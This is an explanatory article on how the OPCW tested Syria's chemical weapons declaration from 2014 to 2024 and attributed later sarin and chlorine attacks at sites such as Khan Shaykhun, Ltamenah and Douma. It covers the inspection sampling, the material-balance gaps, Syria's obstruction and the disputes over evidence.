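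On 14 July 2014 Syria declared a 27th facility, a plant at al-Maliha for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. The plant was in an area the government did not control. By September 2024 inspectors had verified its destruction too, according to the OPCW.

### Who certified what

Under the OPCW Executive Council's decision of November 2013, Syria had to certify when "all of its chemical weapons" had been destroyed in Syria or removed, and the Secretariat had to confirm that each stage of the destruction plan was complete. The plan covered the chemicals and facilities that Syria had declared, and no OPCW certificate stated that Syria had no chemical weapons.

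Syria was to vouch for all the chemical weapons it owned, while the inspectors confirmed only the destruction of those it had declared. Syria had already assured the Council about its declaration in November 2013, saying that it had submitted "all the information in its possession", according to a document published by the OPCW.

The international bodies mostly kept to this distinction when the last chemicals left Latakia on 23 June 2014. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) announced that 100 per cent of Syria's "declared chemical weapons materials" had left the country or been destroyed there. It added that, apart from the 12 production facilities, all of the declared programme was gone. Three weeks later Syria declared the ricin plant. The Joint Mission's statement had been correct when it was made only because it was limited to the declared programme.

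### How "declared" dropped out

US Secretary of State Kerry (2014) said that day, in *Removal of Declared Chemical Materials from Syria*, that "100 percent of the declared chemicals" were out of the country. According to the Arms Control Association, he also raised concerns about reported chlorine attacks and Syria's slowness in destroying production facilities.

In *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria*, Üzümcü (2014) described the cargo precisely, as the last of the chemicals "identified for removal", but then made the looser claim that never before had "an entire arsenal" of a category of weapons of mass destruction left a country during an internal conflict. A reader could easily take this to mean that Syria had nothing left, although he mentioned near the end that parts of the declaration still needed clarification. He corrected that impression when he told reporters, "I can't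 say that Syria doesn't have any chemical weapons," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Last of declared Syrian chemical weapons handed over*.

Others left out the qualification. The Express Tribune's *Last of Syria's declared chemicals removed for destruction* (2014) reported the Syrian foreign ministry's announcement that the "final cargo of chemical agents" had left the country. *OPCW announces removal of last shipment of chemicals from Syria* (2014), from the Russian state news agency TASS, opens by attributing a similar claim to Üzümcü, that the last shipment of chemical weapons had been removed. It then quotes his actual words about chemicals "identified for removal", which make a narrower claim.

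When destruction ended, some headlines again left out the word "declared", implying that Syria had disarmed. In a press release on 4 January 2016, the OPCW said that Veolia's work "completes destruction of all chemical weapons declared by the Syrian Arab Republic". CNN (2016) kept "declared" in its first sentence. Fox News kept it in the article but ran the headline "American firm destroys final remnants of Syria's chemical weapons arsenal". The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* also omitted the word from its headline but gave the OPCW's full sentence below.

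The "100 per cent" figure referred to a list that Syria had written and was still amending, though it is easily mistaken for a measurement of Syria's whole arsenal. In August 2014, when the *Cape Ray* finished its work, Ban welcomed the destruction of the declared material and urged Syria to ensure that the whole programme was eliminated, according to UN News' *UN chief welcomes destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons material* (2014). When the last cylinders were gone in January 2016, Üzümcü said that the OPCW was still trying to clarify the declaration and to address the "ongoing use of toxic chemicals as weapons" in Syria.

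## Testing whether the declaration was complete, 2014 to 2024

In April 2014, while Syrian trucks were still taking chemicals to Latakia, several governments told the Executive Council that they doubted whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. Üzümcü responded by sending a group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to Damascus to check it. The team worked on the question until June 2025. By September 2024, according to the OPCW, it had held 28 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials and recorded 26 outstanding issues, meaning gaps, discrepancies or inconsistencies in the declaration, of which it had resolved seven. Syria had amended the declaration 20 times.

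The team showed that Syria had left a good deal out of its 2013 declaration, but it could not establish whether Syria still had chemical weapons.

### Documents, interviews and samples

A declaration is most naturally tested against the programme's own records, such as production logs and reports to senior officers. Syria told the team that in many cases these records did not exist or were inaccessible, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The two sides therefore agreed to gather the information instead through technical meetings with Syrian experts, interviews with people who had worked in the programme, visits to declared sites and other places of interest, and chemical samples.

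Samples could provide stronger evidence against an official account than a witness could. Chemical agents break down, but their breakdown products and leftover ingredients can stay in soil, concrete and pipes for years. OPCW-approved laboratories analysed the samples, and the team compared the results with Syria's account of each site. If a laboratory found signs of VX at a plant that Syria had declared as handling sarin, Syria had to explain the discrepancy.

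During eight days in Syria in April 2019, the team visited five sites, took 33 samples and interviewed one person.

Syrian officials took part in all of the team's work, including the interviews and the sampling, and the team gave them copies of its recordings and laboratory results. That made it harder for Syria to claim later that inspectors had tampered with a sample. But witnesses had to discuss a secret weapons programme in front of officials from the government that had run it, and the government always knew which evidence it had to explain. According to Reuters' *How Syria continued to gas its people as the world looked on* (2017), military officials in Damascus told witnesses to change their statements partway through interviews.

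### Two thousand bombs and 85 tonnes of agent

The team also tried to draw up a material balance, a check that what the programme had made or bought equalled what it had used, destroyed and declared. If the totals differ, something is missing from the account.

Syria said that it had once had 2,000 unfilled aerial bombs for chemical agents. By its account, it had converted them into conventional bombs and then used or destroyed them. Üzümcü told Reuters in 2017 that the OPCW had not seen a single example of a converted bomb. The balance therefore looked like this:

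| | Syria's account | What inspectors could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs Syria said it had had | 2,000 | 2,000, on Syria's word |
| Converted, then used or destroyed | 2,000 | 0 |
| Remaining | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 2,000 |

For comparison, inspectors had watched Syria destroy only about 1,260 munitions. The team also doubted that anyone would have converted the bombs, because the work would have cost more than it was worth, according to *Chemical weapons in Syria*, an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world. Syria did not produce a converted bomb, an identifiable fragment, workshop orders or similar evidence to support its account.

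The figures for chemicals had a similar gap. Syria told inspectors in 2014 and 2015 that its researchers had consumed 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard and 15 tonnes of nerve agent, a total of 85 tonnes, or about 6.5 per cent of the 1,308 tonnes it declared for destruction. People involved in the inspections told Reuters that research would need only a fraction of the amounts claimed, and that inspectors did not find them "scientifically credible".

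A material balance depends on the accuracy of its starting figure, which also came from Syria. If Syria had understated how much it produced, the account could have balanced while a stock stayed hidden. An honest government's account could also fail to balance, since a programme that has run for decades will have lost material to spills, failed batches and unrecorded disposal. By 2023 the OPCW could not fully verify what had become of several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors and several thousand large-calibre munitions, some or all of which may have ceased to exist years earlier.

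### The samples of 2016

By the summer of 2016, the team had enough laboratory results to challenge Syria's account of its programme. The OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016) reported that most of the samples contained unexpected or undeclared chemicals.

Syria had originally declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after talks with the team. The samples pointed to activities involving five more. Syria then admitted to research on one and gave no adequate explanation for the other four. The Secretariat judged many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible. Some of Syria's new information contradicted its earlier statements, and the number of outstanding issues had been rising steadily since 2014.

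The team also disputed the status of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state research body with branches at Barzah and Jamrayah. Syria had declared parts of the centre, but only under the Convention's articles on permitted activities and protection against chemical weapons. The Secretariat concluded that Syria should also declare all the relevant parts under Article III, which covers weapons programmes.

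Switzerland called the sampling results "alarming", and the European Union said Syria could not show that it had given up its chemical capabilities, according to *Chemical and biological security threats* by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Secretariat thought more talks were unlikely to achieve much unless Syria changed its approach. For nearly three years afterwards, it dealt with the declaration mainly by letter.

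The Executive Council had ordered twice-yearly inspections of Barzah and Jamrayah. In November 2018 an inspector's sample from Barzah contained a Schedule 2 chemical. Laboratories reported that it could have formed when a certain Schedule 1 chemical reacted with water, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW was still waiting for a satisfactory explanation in September 2024.

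Syria confirmed some of the 2016 results in April 2019, when it acknowledged research and development on some of the agents found in the samples, according to the OPCW's *Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2019).

### Three explanations for al-Sayed

The OPCW publishes little about individual sites. Much of what is known about them comes from the journalist Colum Lynch, who obtained a confidential report by the team and described it in *Foreign Policy* magazine. al-bab summarises his account of two underground facilities.

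One was al-Sayed, about 25 miles west of Homs. Syria said that it had meant to mix sarin and fill munitions there but had never finished the project. The inspectors nevertheless found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil. Over the following months, Syrian officials offered three explanations:

1. International sanctions had forced Syria to equip al-Sayed with parts from other facilities, and the parts were already contaminated.
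2. The army had moved equipment around the country to keep it from rebels, and the trucks' tyres had carried the chemicals in.
3. About ten years earlier, a top-secret experiment to combine sarin and VX in one warhead had failed and caused a large spill.

The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible. Syria had no original documents for the experiment, and an experiment at al-Sayed would contradict its earlier claim that the site was an unfinished project.

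The other facility was Hafir 1, on the outskirts of Damascus. Inspectors found sarin in equipment for mixing the agent and loading it into missiles, and in two mobile filling units parked above ground. They also found traces of ingredients for VX, which Syria had not at first acknowledged using there. Here too, according to Lynch, the officials' explanations kept changing and often contradicted each other.

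### A plant declared as never used

In 2020 the team reviewed everything it had collected since 2014 about one production facility, which Syria had declared was never used to make or load chemical weapons. According to SIPRI, the team concluded that "production and/or weaponisation of chemical warfare nerve agents" had taken place there. The OPCW did not name the facility, and it is unclear whether it was one of the two that Lynch described.

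This conclusion also affected the material balance. By declaring that the plant had never operated, Syria had in effect put its output at zero. If the plant had made or loaded nerve agent, Syria had to add an unknown quantity to the production side and explain what had happened to it. On 21 October 2020 the Secretariat asked Syria to declare the types and quantities. Syria had not answered by June 2022, according to an OPCW report that Guterres (2022) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General*.

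In September 2020 the team also took samples from large storage containers at a declared facility and found an undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria had not declared producing. The team studied Syria's information and concluded that it did not explain the result, according to UN Press. In 2021 the team opened a new outstanding issue.

Contaminated tyres could not put undiluted agent inside a storage container, though they might conceivably leave a trace in the soil. Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor as Director-General, told the Executive Council in March 2021 that "unknown, potentially significant quantities" of chemical warfare agents remained undeclared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors Find New CW Agent in Syria*. The OPCW did not publish the agent's name or the amount the containers had held.

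### A smelter, two cylinders and a visa

The inspectors had suspected obstruction from early on. In the spring of 2015, a Syrian general escorted a team to a warehouse outside Damascus and kept it waiting in a car for about an hour. When he let the inspectors in, the building was empty. The Syrians said they had been getting permission for the visit. The inspectors told Reuters' sources that they saw no reason an empty building should need special approval, and suspected that someone had been clearing it out.

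In 2015 Syria agreed to keep the remains of destroyed munitions and production equipment where they were, so that the team could use them to clear up discrepancies. When the team returned in April 2019, the remains were missing from several sites. A senior officer said he had ordered them taken to a nearby smelting company, which had melted them down. The OPCW noted that this would leave less scientific evidence for its discussions with Syria. Inspectors could no longer sample the remains or count the munitions among them.

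On the same visit the team noticed gas cylinders beside a road behind a declared production facility. Syrian officials said they had already declared them, but the Secretariat could not confirm this or establish what the cylinders were for, so it recorded another issue.

Two other cylinders were evidence in the investigation of a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. OPCW inspectors had last examined them in November 2020. The inspectors were supposed to take them to The Hague, but Syria said it could not let the cylinders leave the country, according to UN News' *Work still remains on destruction of Syria chemical weapons*. The Secretariat told Syria not to open, move or alter the cylinders without its written consent.

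In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former production facility the month before had destroyed both cylinders. The facility was about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them. Even if the attack happened as Syria reported, somebody had moved the cylinders there without permission. The Secretariat asked for an explanation and for any remains of the cylinders, but had received no reply by September 2024.

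By then Syria had also held up the consultations for more than two years. The team completed its 24th round in February 2021. In a statement published by the OPCW (2021), Arias told the Security Council that he had announced the next round for 18 May and that the Secretariat had requested visas on 5 May. The Secretariat got no answer and had to postpone the trip twice. Syria then repeatedly refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. When the Secretariat suggested a smaller meeting in Beirut, Syria insisted that the expert not attend.

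The Secretariat tried to make do without full consultations:

- In May 2022 it proposed to handle the issues by letter, although it expected this to achieve less. Syria agreed.
- In September 2022 it sent a list of the declarations and documents that it was still waiting for. A year later Syria had sent nothing that could help close an issue.
- In January and April 2023 it sent reduced teams to Syria. They could take samples but could not hold technical consultations.

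On 4 October 2023, Syria was still imposing conditions on the next round of talks. The next day, the Secretariat gave it the results of the April samples, which showed unexpected chemicals at two sites. On 9 October, according to the OPCW, Syria accepted the talks without conditions. The published record does not show whether the results led Syria to drop its conditions.

### New issues in 2024

In November 2023, the OPCW reported that the April 2023 samples contained indicators of several undeclared chemical warfare agents. Syria missed the 20 October deadline for explaining these indicators and sent its response on 23 November. In June 2024, the Secretariat again asked for scientifically plausible explanations that it could verify. It warned that it might otherwise open new issues, according to the report enclosed by Guterres (2024) in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*.

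Syria replied on 21 June, but the team was not satisfied. In July it opened two more outstanding issues over the samples from September 2020 and April 2023. It thought the results pointed to possible undeclared "full-scale development and production" of chemical weapons at two declared sites, which would have been much more serious than the research Syria had admitted to in 2019.

In September 2024, during the last round of consultations before the government fell, the team interviewed two senior officials from the Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Syria also handed over original production logs from a former production facility, ten years after the team started asking for original documents.

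### What the amendments added

Syria had submitted 17 of its 20 amendments by the time of the OPCW's ten-year review in September 2023. They added:

- one production facility and four research and development facilities, including the Scientific Studies and Research Centre
- research and development on five agents that Syria had not declared before
- several thousand munitions, which Syria declared or otherwise acknowledged
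- equipment found at several sites and then destroyed
- details of weapons tests

Syria's first declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites. By July 2025, the total had grown to 46 facilities at 26 locations (OPCW, 2025). The five extra facilities match the one production facility and four research facilities that the amendments added.

The number of unresolved issues hardly changed after October 2020, when it stood at 19 after the team had closed three. The issue of the storage containers brought the number to 20. In the year to September 2024 the team closed three more and opened two, which left 19 again. In 2023 the OPCW considered that several issues needed only minor action from Syria, such as submitting a document, while others concerned large quantities of agent.

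### Syria's defence

After Arias criticised it in the Security Council, Syria set out its case in *Identical letters dated 21 June 2021* (2021). It said that its chemical weapons programme had run for more than 45 years and that some of the people involved had retired, died or been killed. It also said that many documents had been lost in the war, especially at facilities that armed groups had captured, and that the army had had to move equipment. Syria said it had asked the OPCW for help with the declaration because it lacked the expertise to write one.

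Syria also argued that other countries regularly amended their declarations. It cited Germany, which in late 2013 had declared a facility that produced nitrogen mustard in 2011 and 2012, and said the OPCW had treated this as routine. It said Western governments were using the team to pressure it and had told the team to keep issues open. It denied ever refusing a visa and said the two sides had not agreed on a date. According to the letter, the OPCW had also ignored objections from Russia and other states to its work on Douma.

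Some of this is reasonable, since wars destroy archives and the Convention expects states to correct their declarations. But Syria's amendments added a production facility and thousands of munitions, and the OPCW said its own inquiries had led to those amendments. An officer also sent evidence to a smelter after Syria had agreed to keep it, which the war had not made necessary.

In May 2022 Syria's own foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, contradicted the denial about visas when he wrote to Arias that the next round could go ahead only if the lead technical expert was excluded. The letter of June 2021 also claimed that the inspection teams had received proof that the Scientific Studies and Research Centre had "no links to the chemical weapon issue", but by then Syria had already declared the centre as a research and development facility in the 17 amendments. The team also closed seven issues,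 so it did not follow any orders it may have had to keep them all open.

### Why the finding stopped short of proof

Every month the Secretariat repeated that Syria's declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete". Syria had to give a full account of its programme, and the Secretariat had to say whether it could verify that account. Its statement meant that it could not, which is a narrower claim than that Syria was hiding weapons. The Secretariat could refuse to accept the declaration without proving that Syria had hidden anything.

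Proving concealment would have required different evidence. A chemical trace shows that an agent was once present, but rarely how much there was or when. The Convention did not bind Syria before the autumn of 2013, so a residue from ten years earlier would show that Syria had omitted an activity from its declaration, but not that it had kept any weapons. The 2,000 bombs might have been in a bunker, or they might have been scrap for years. When the team rejected one of Syria's explanations, one remaining possibility was that the officials at the meeting did not know the truth.

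Üzümcü kept to this distinction in his 2017 interview with Reuters. "I am not able to say that there was a violation," he said, though he acknowledged gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, thought he should have put more pressure on Syria and supported his inspectors better. Üzümcü replied that it was not his job to ensure states complied fully.

Kane's argument about pressure had some merit, because the inspectors depended for access on the Syrian government, which faced few consequences for obstructing them. But even a tougher Director-General would have needed a member state to request a challenge inspection, and none did. The team therefore took most of its samples at sites that Syria had listed, where it was more likely to find traces of past work than a hidden stockpile.

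Bad record-keeping could explain some of the 26 issues, but by 2021 it no longer convincingly explained all of them, given the undiluted agent in the storage containers and the nerve agent work at a plant that Syria had declared as never used. Deliberate concealment was more likely, although the team had found no hidden weapons. The Conference of the States Parties had already gone further in June 2018, when it stated that Syria's use of chemical weapons established "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy all of them.

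## Investigating the chemical attacks that followed accession

On 24 March 2017, a Syrian military aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the outskirts of Ltamenah, an opposition-held village north-west of the city of Hama. A plant in Texas had destroyed the last of Syria's declared chemicals more than a year earlier. Among the sarin attacks that OPCW investigators identified, this was the first to take place after the declared stockpile left the country.

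Attacks like this became the strongest evidence against Syria's declaration. The residues that inspectors had found at Syria's sites might have dated from before it joined the Convention, but sarin poisoned people in March 2017, when Syria was supposed to have none. The attacks also left evidence in places the government did not control, so its officials could not have the remains of the weapons melted down.

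### Three bodies with different powers

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, establishes whether chemicals were used as weapons, but it is not allowed to say who used them. Its investigators draw on samples, interviews, medical records and videos, and express their conclusions in degrees of likelihood. They concluded that sarin was "very likely" used at Ltamenah on 24 March 2017 and "more than likely" used there on 30 March. Samples from the reported site of the 30 March attack contained sarin, but gaps in the evidence kept the investigators from confirming the attack "with absolute certainty", according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

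By June 2019 the mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents. In March 2026 the Secretariat was still preparing a report on five further allegations covering 16 reported incidents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

Researchers outside the OPCW counted many more. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, examined 498 reported chemical attacks from the whole civil war and judged 336 of them credible or confirmed. They attributed about 98 per cent of these to the government and the rest to the jihadist group Islamic State. They worked mainly from witness accounts, open sources and the records of partner organisations, and graded each incident by how well the evidence supported it. They had no laboratory samples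 for most incidents, so their count is more reliable as an estimate of the scale of chemical warfare in Syria than as evidence about any single attack.

In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible for the attacks. It could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. Its three-member leadership panel required "sufficient credible and reliable evidence", with independent sources to corroborate every significant element. Syria cooperated with the Mechanism to a fair degree, at least in 2017, when it handed over records and let investigators interview officials and visit an airbase.

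The Mechanism decided six cases, according to SIPRI. It held the government responsible for three chlorine attacks, at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015, and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The attack on Talmenes came while Syrian trucks were still taking the declared stockpile to Latakia. The Mechanism attributed two attacks with mustard agent to Islamic State, at Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016.

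Investigators attributed the Umm Hawsh attack to Islamic State largely on the basis of geography. The mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres, so only Islamic State and the Syrian Democratic Forces, the militia that held the village, were close enough to have fired them. The shells came from the east or south-east, where Islamic State had its positions. Forensic experts judged the one shell they could examine to be makeshift. An attack of this kind is not in itself evidence that the Syrian government had hidden weapons.

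Russia vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate, which ran out in November 2017. In June 2018, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports, two thirds of the OPCW's voting members created a successor under the OPCW alone, the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The IIT started work in June 2019. It may examine any incident that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or found likely and on which the Mechanism never ruled. Of the 39 incidents, 33 were eligible, and the IIT chose nine to start with, based on the number of casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the chemical involved.

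The IIT's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds". In the IIT's first report, the OPCW (2020) defined this as having enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. International Criminal Court judges apply a similarly worded test before issuing an arrest warrant, and a conviction requires much more. The IIT cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has breached the Convention. The Executive Council and the Conference decide whether a state has done so.

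By March 2026 it had issued five reports on seven incidents:

| Date | Place | Chemical | User, according to the IIT | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Mustard agent | Islamic State | 11 named people |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 35 named people injured, dozens more affected |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 16 |
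| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Syrian air force | At least 30 |
| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 60 |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian air force | At least 12 |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 43 named people killed, dozens more affected |

The Saraqib figure comes from Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). The attack on Marea took place 11 days after an earlier attack on the town that the Mechanism had already attributed to Islamic State. Abdulghany sets out the same seven cases in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, an article on the Syrian Network for Human Rights website.

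The Mechanism and the IIT have together attributed 13 incidents, ten to the government and three to Islamic State. The IIT has still not ruled on three of the nine incidents on its first list, all three from April 2014.

### The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017 sarin spread through Khan Shaykhun, a town about 15 kilometres north of Ltamenah. It killed nearly 100 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Syria*. There was a dispute over how the chemical had got there, but nobody seriously disputed that it was sarin or something very like it. The Syrian government gave the Fact-Finding Mission its own material as evidence, and the OPCW (2017) noted that the chemical's identity was "not questioned".

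The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes how investigators started with eight scenarios and narrowed the possible sources of the sarin to either a bomb from an aircraft or an explosive device on the ground. Experts who studied images of the crater that the sarin came from found that a heavy object travelling at high speed had most likely made it, and that the metal inside looked like the remains of a thin-walled aerial bomb. They could not completely rule out a device on the ground, but such a device would have done more damage to the surroundings, and no witness reported anyone planting or detonating one.

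Syria's account of its flights that day was inconsistent. The air force's records did not mention Khan Shaykhun, and its representative denied that any Syrian aircraft had attacked the town. But the government had twice announced that month that its aircraft had bombed the town with conventional weapons at around midday. Videos authenticated by forensic experts show four plumes from explosions over the town between 6.42 and 6.52 in the morning, about five hours earlier. The Mechanism also concluded that a Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity between 6.30 and 7.00, and it was "confident" that Syria was responsible.

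Investigators never examined the crater themselves. By the time the Mechanism took the case, somebody had disturbed it and filled it with concrete, and the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist group, controlled the town. In October 2017 members of the Mechanism visited Shayrat, the Syrian airbase under suspicion, but took no samples because they saw little chance of finding traces of sarin on such a large base without knowing where to look.

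Russia criticised both decisions. Finding sarin on the tarmac at Shayrat would have strengthened the case, but not finding any six months after the attack would have meant very little.

### Comparing the sarin with Syria's stockpile

To find out where the sarin had come from, chemists examined the impurities in the samples. The raw materials and production method leave by-products, some of which remain in the finished agent and can be detected in its residue. Sarin from one source should therefore have a recognisable set of impurities.

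The OPCW could make this comparison because it had samples of the main sarin ingredient from the stockpile that Syria gave up. The IIT's work on Ltamenah went roughly as follows:

1. Three OPCW-approved laboratories analysed five samples of the ingredient from Syria's stockpile, using several techniques.
2. One laboratory made sarin from two of these samples, and from its own supply of the ingredient as a comparison.
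3. Experts compared the impurities with those in samples from Ltamenah, Khan Shaykhun and earlier sarin attacks in Syria.

The impurities correlated strongly. The Mechanism had already commissioned a separate study for Khan Shaykhun, which concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stock. The IIT found no other state or group known to have made sarin in this way. The reference samples that later linked Syria's programme to the attacks came from the declared chemicals it handed over to the OPCW in 2014.

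Independent scientists cannot check the detailed results because the OPCW classified them, but every member state, including Syria and Russia, can read them. The Mechanism also cautioned that a match showed where the ingredient had come from but did not identify who had released the sarin. Investigators needed evidence about the bombs and the aircraft to establish that.

### The bombs at Ltamenah

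Both sarin attacks on Ltamenah happened at about six in the morning. Opposition areas had networks of spotters who watched airbases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned people of air strikes. According to information from these networks and other flight data, Syrian Su-22s from Shayrat flew over Ltamenah on both days. On 30 March, one took off at 5.36 and was back by 6.03. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that part of the country, and the IIT's flight data showed no aircraft from the US-led coalition in the area.

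Munitions specialists concluded that the fragments very likely came from the M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria had developed and built. Syria said that by 1 November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s or converted them into conventional bombs and used them. If the specialists were right, Syria's unverifiable account was false for at least the two bombs that fell on Ltamenah.

The specialists also considered whether the fragments could have come from a converted bomb. They thought a bomb full of conventional explosive would have broken into smaller, sharper pieces and scattered them further. Laboratories then opened three bomb parts from the 30 March attack and found chemicals inside that were consistent with Syria's sarin. The parts were very difficult to open, so someone trying to fake the attack would have had trouble putting the chemicals there.

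The weakest part of the evidence was the fragments' chain of custody, because OPCW investigators had not collected them at the craters. The most important piece from 24 March reached the Fact-Finding Mission in February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. The IIT used videos and interviews to reconstruct where that piece had been since the attack, and it set aside another fragment whose history and origin it could not confirm.

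The IIT found no evidence that rebels had captured sarin or bombs from the army, although it was conceivable. Syria's defenders could not easily blame theft, because Syria had repeatedly insisted that its stockpile had never left its control.

The IIT also considered whether an armed group could have planted contaminated fragments taken from an old weapons-testing range. According to its information, however, Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin. The group would also have had to plant the fragments just as Syrian aircraft were overhead, and then do almost nothing to publicise the attack. The Fact-Finding Mission first heard about the 24 March incident while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

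The IIT thought that attacks of this kind only happened on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, and it found no sign of a rogue unit. But it could not establish who had given the orders for these attacks.

The existence of the sarin matters more for the declaration than who gave the order. Syria had either kept back some of the ingredients in 2013, which would make its initial declaration false, or made more afterwards, which would mean it had secretly continued a programme it had promised to give up. It is hard to tell which from the impurities, because a new batch made in the same way from the same raw materials might look much like an old one. The Mechanism's finding about the original stock favours the first possibility.

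The IIT also received information that in March 2017 Syria was storing sarin ingredients at Him Shinshar, in Homs governorate, and that former members of a supposedly disbanded chemical weapons unit were at Shayrat. None of this established how much sarin Syria had left, since a few bombs prove only that an undeclared supply existed. In May 2026 inspectors recovered aerial bombs of types compatible with those used in the attacks, according to Abdulghany.

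### What a chlorine attack reveals

On 25 March 2017, between the two sarin attacks, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, which staff had moved into a cave to protect it from air strikes. Soil and mud near the cylinders from that day's attack contained more chloride than samples taken 50 and 150 metres away, as expected if the cylinders had leaked chlorine. But the IIT acknowledged that no single chemical could prove where the gas had come from. It blamed the government largely because there was evidence that a helicopter had dropped the cylinder, and nobody fighting the government had aircraft in the area.

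A chlorine attack breaches the Convention regardless of where the army got the gas, but it is much weaker evidence than a sarin attack about whether the declaration was complete. An army can take a chlorine cylinder from a waterworks a few days before using it, so the cylinder would not have been on any stockpile list. Even if Syria had declared every weapon it owned in October 2013, it could still have attacked Talmenes with chlorine the following April.

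Investigators can sometimes learn more when they have the cylinder itself, as they did for the attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission received it in April 2017, and the OPCW (2022) announced the mission's conclusion that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon there. The IIT measured the cylinder again, and specialists looked for signs of chlorine in its internal corrosion, its paint and the remains of its brass valve. They also considered whether the chemical evidence could fit a staged attack.

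In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that the IIT had found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one cylinder while the government was trying to stop an opposition advance on Hama. The helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The cylinder struck a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, ruptured and released chlorine into the valley.

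This was the first IIT investigation with which Syria cooperated. The government that took over after Assad fled in December 2024 gave the team full access to the country and handed over documents relevant to the attack. That government had reasons to welcome a finding against Assad, but by then the OPCW had held the cylinder for more than seven years and the Fact-Finding Mission had already reached its conclusion about chlorine.

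In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to the IIT's table of markings on the cylinder, saying that manufacturers intend industrial gas cylinders for multiple uses. Markings can help investigators trace a cylinder but cannot show how its owner meant to use it.

### The dispute over Douma

Forty-three people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus, on the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive to retake the city. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the building's roof, and a second cylinder was in a bedroom in another building. Fact-Finding Mission inspectors took samples at both buildings two weeks later.

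In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine gas, as a weapon. It considered it "possible" that the two cylinders were the source. The mission could not say who was responsible, but responsibility depended heavily on how the cylinders had arrived. Only the government and its allies had aircraft over Douma, so cylinders dropped from the air would point to them. If the cylinders had not fallen from the air, someone on the ground had placed them in an area that the opposition held.

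Two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed with the mission, and documents setting out their views leaked in 2019. In an engineering assessment, Ian Henderson compared the damage to the cylinders and roofs with what he would expect from a fall, and thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. The other inspector complained in an internal email in June 2018 that the edited version of a draft report overstated the levels of chlorinated compounds in the samples and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine exposure.

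According to an AFP report in the Bangkok Post (2023), the leaks cast doubt on the OPCW's findings. They also supported Syria and Russia's claim that rescue workers had staged the attack at the behest of the United States.

An OPCW inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020, found that Henderson and another inspector had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias, then Director-General, argued that neither had seen all the evidence. The OPCW said Henderson had helped the mission but was not a member of it. The other inspector had left before the mission did most of its work.

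These were good reasons to give their views less weight, but the inquiry was about the leaks and did not test Henderson's calculations. A breach of confidentiality does not show that an inspector was wrong about a hole in a roof. Because the OPCW concentrated on the two men's conduct and standing, people who already distrusted it could still regard the engineering question as open.

The IIT examined that question again for its January 2023 report on Douma (OPCW, 2023). It hired two experts who were new to the case, one on falling objects and one on missile trajectories. The investigation included simulations of almost 80,000 trajectories and trials in which two outside institutions dropped cylinders. A third laboratory joined the two that the Fact-Finding Mission had used, and a toxicologist, also new to the case, used two independent models of how the gas had spread to help assess the medical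 evidence.

The IIT also tested several versions of the claim that the attack was staged. In these versions, people had put the cylinders over holes left by earlier shelling, dropped them from neighbouring buildings or launched them from the ground. They had then poured household bleach around the sites or brought in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere. The team found no concrete information to support any of these versions.

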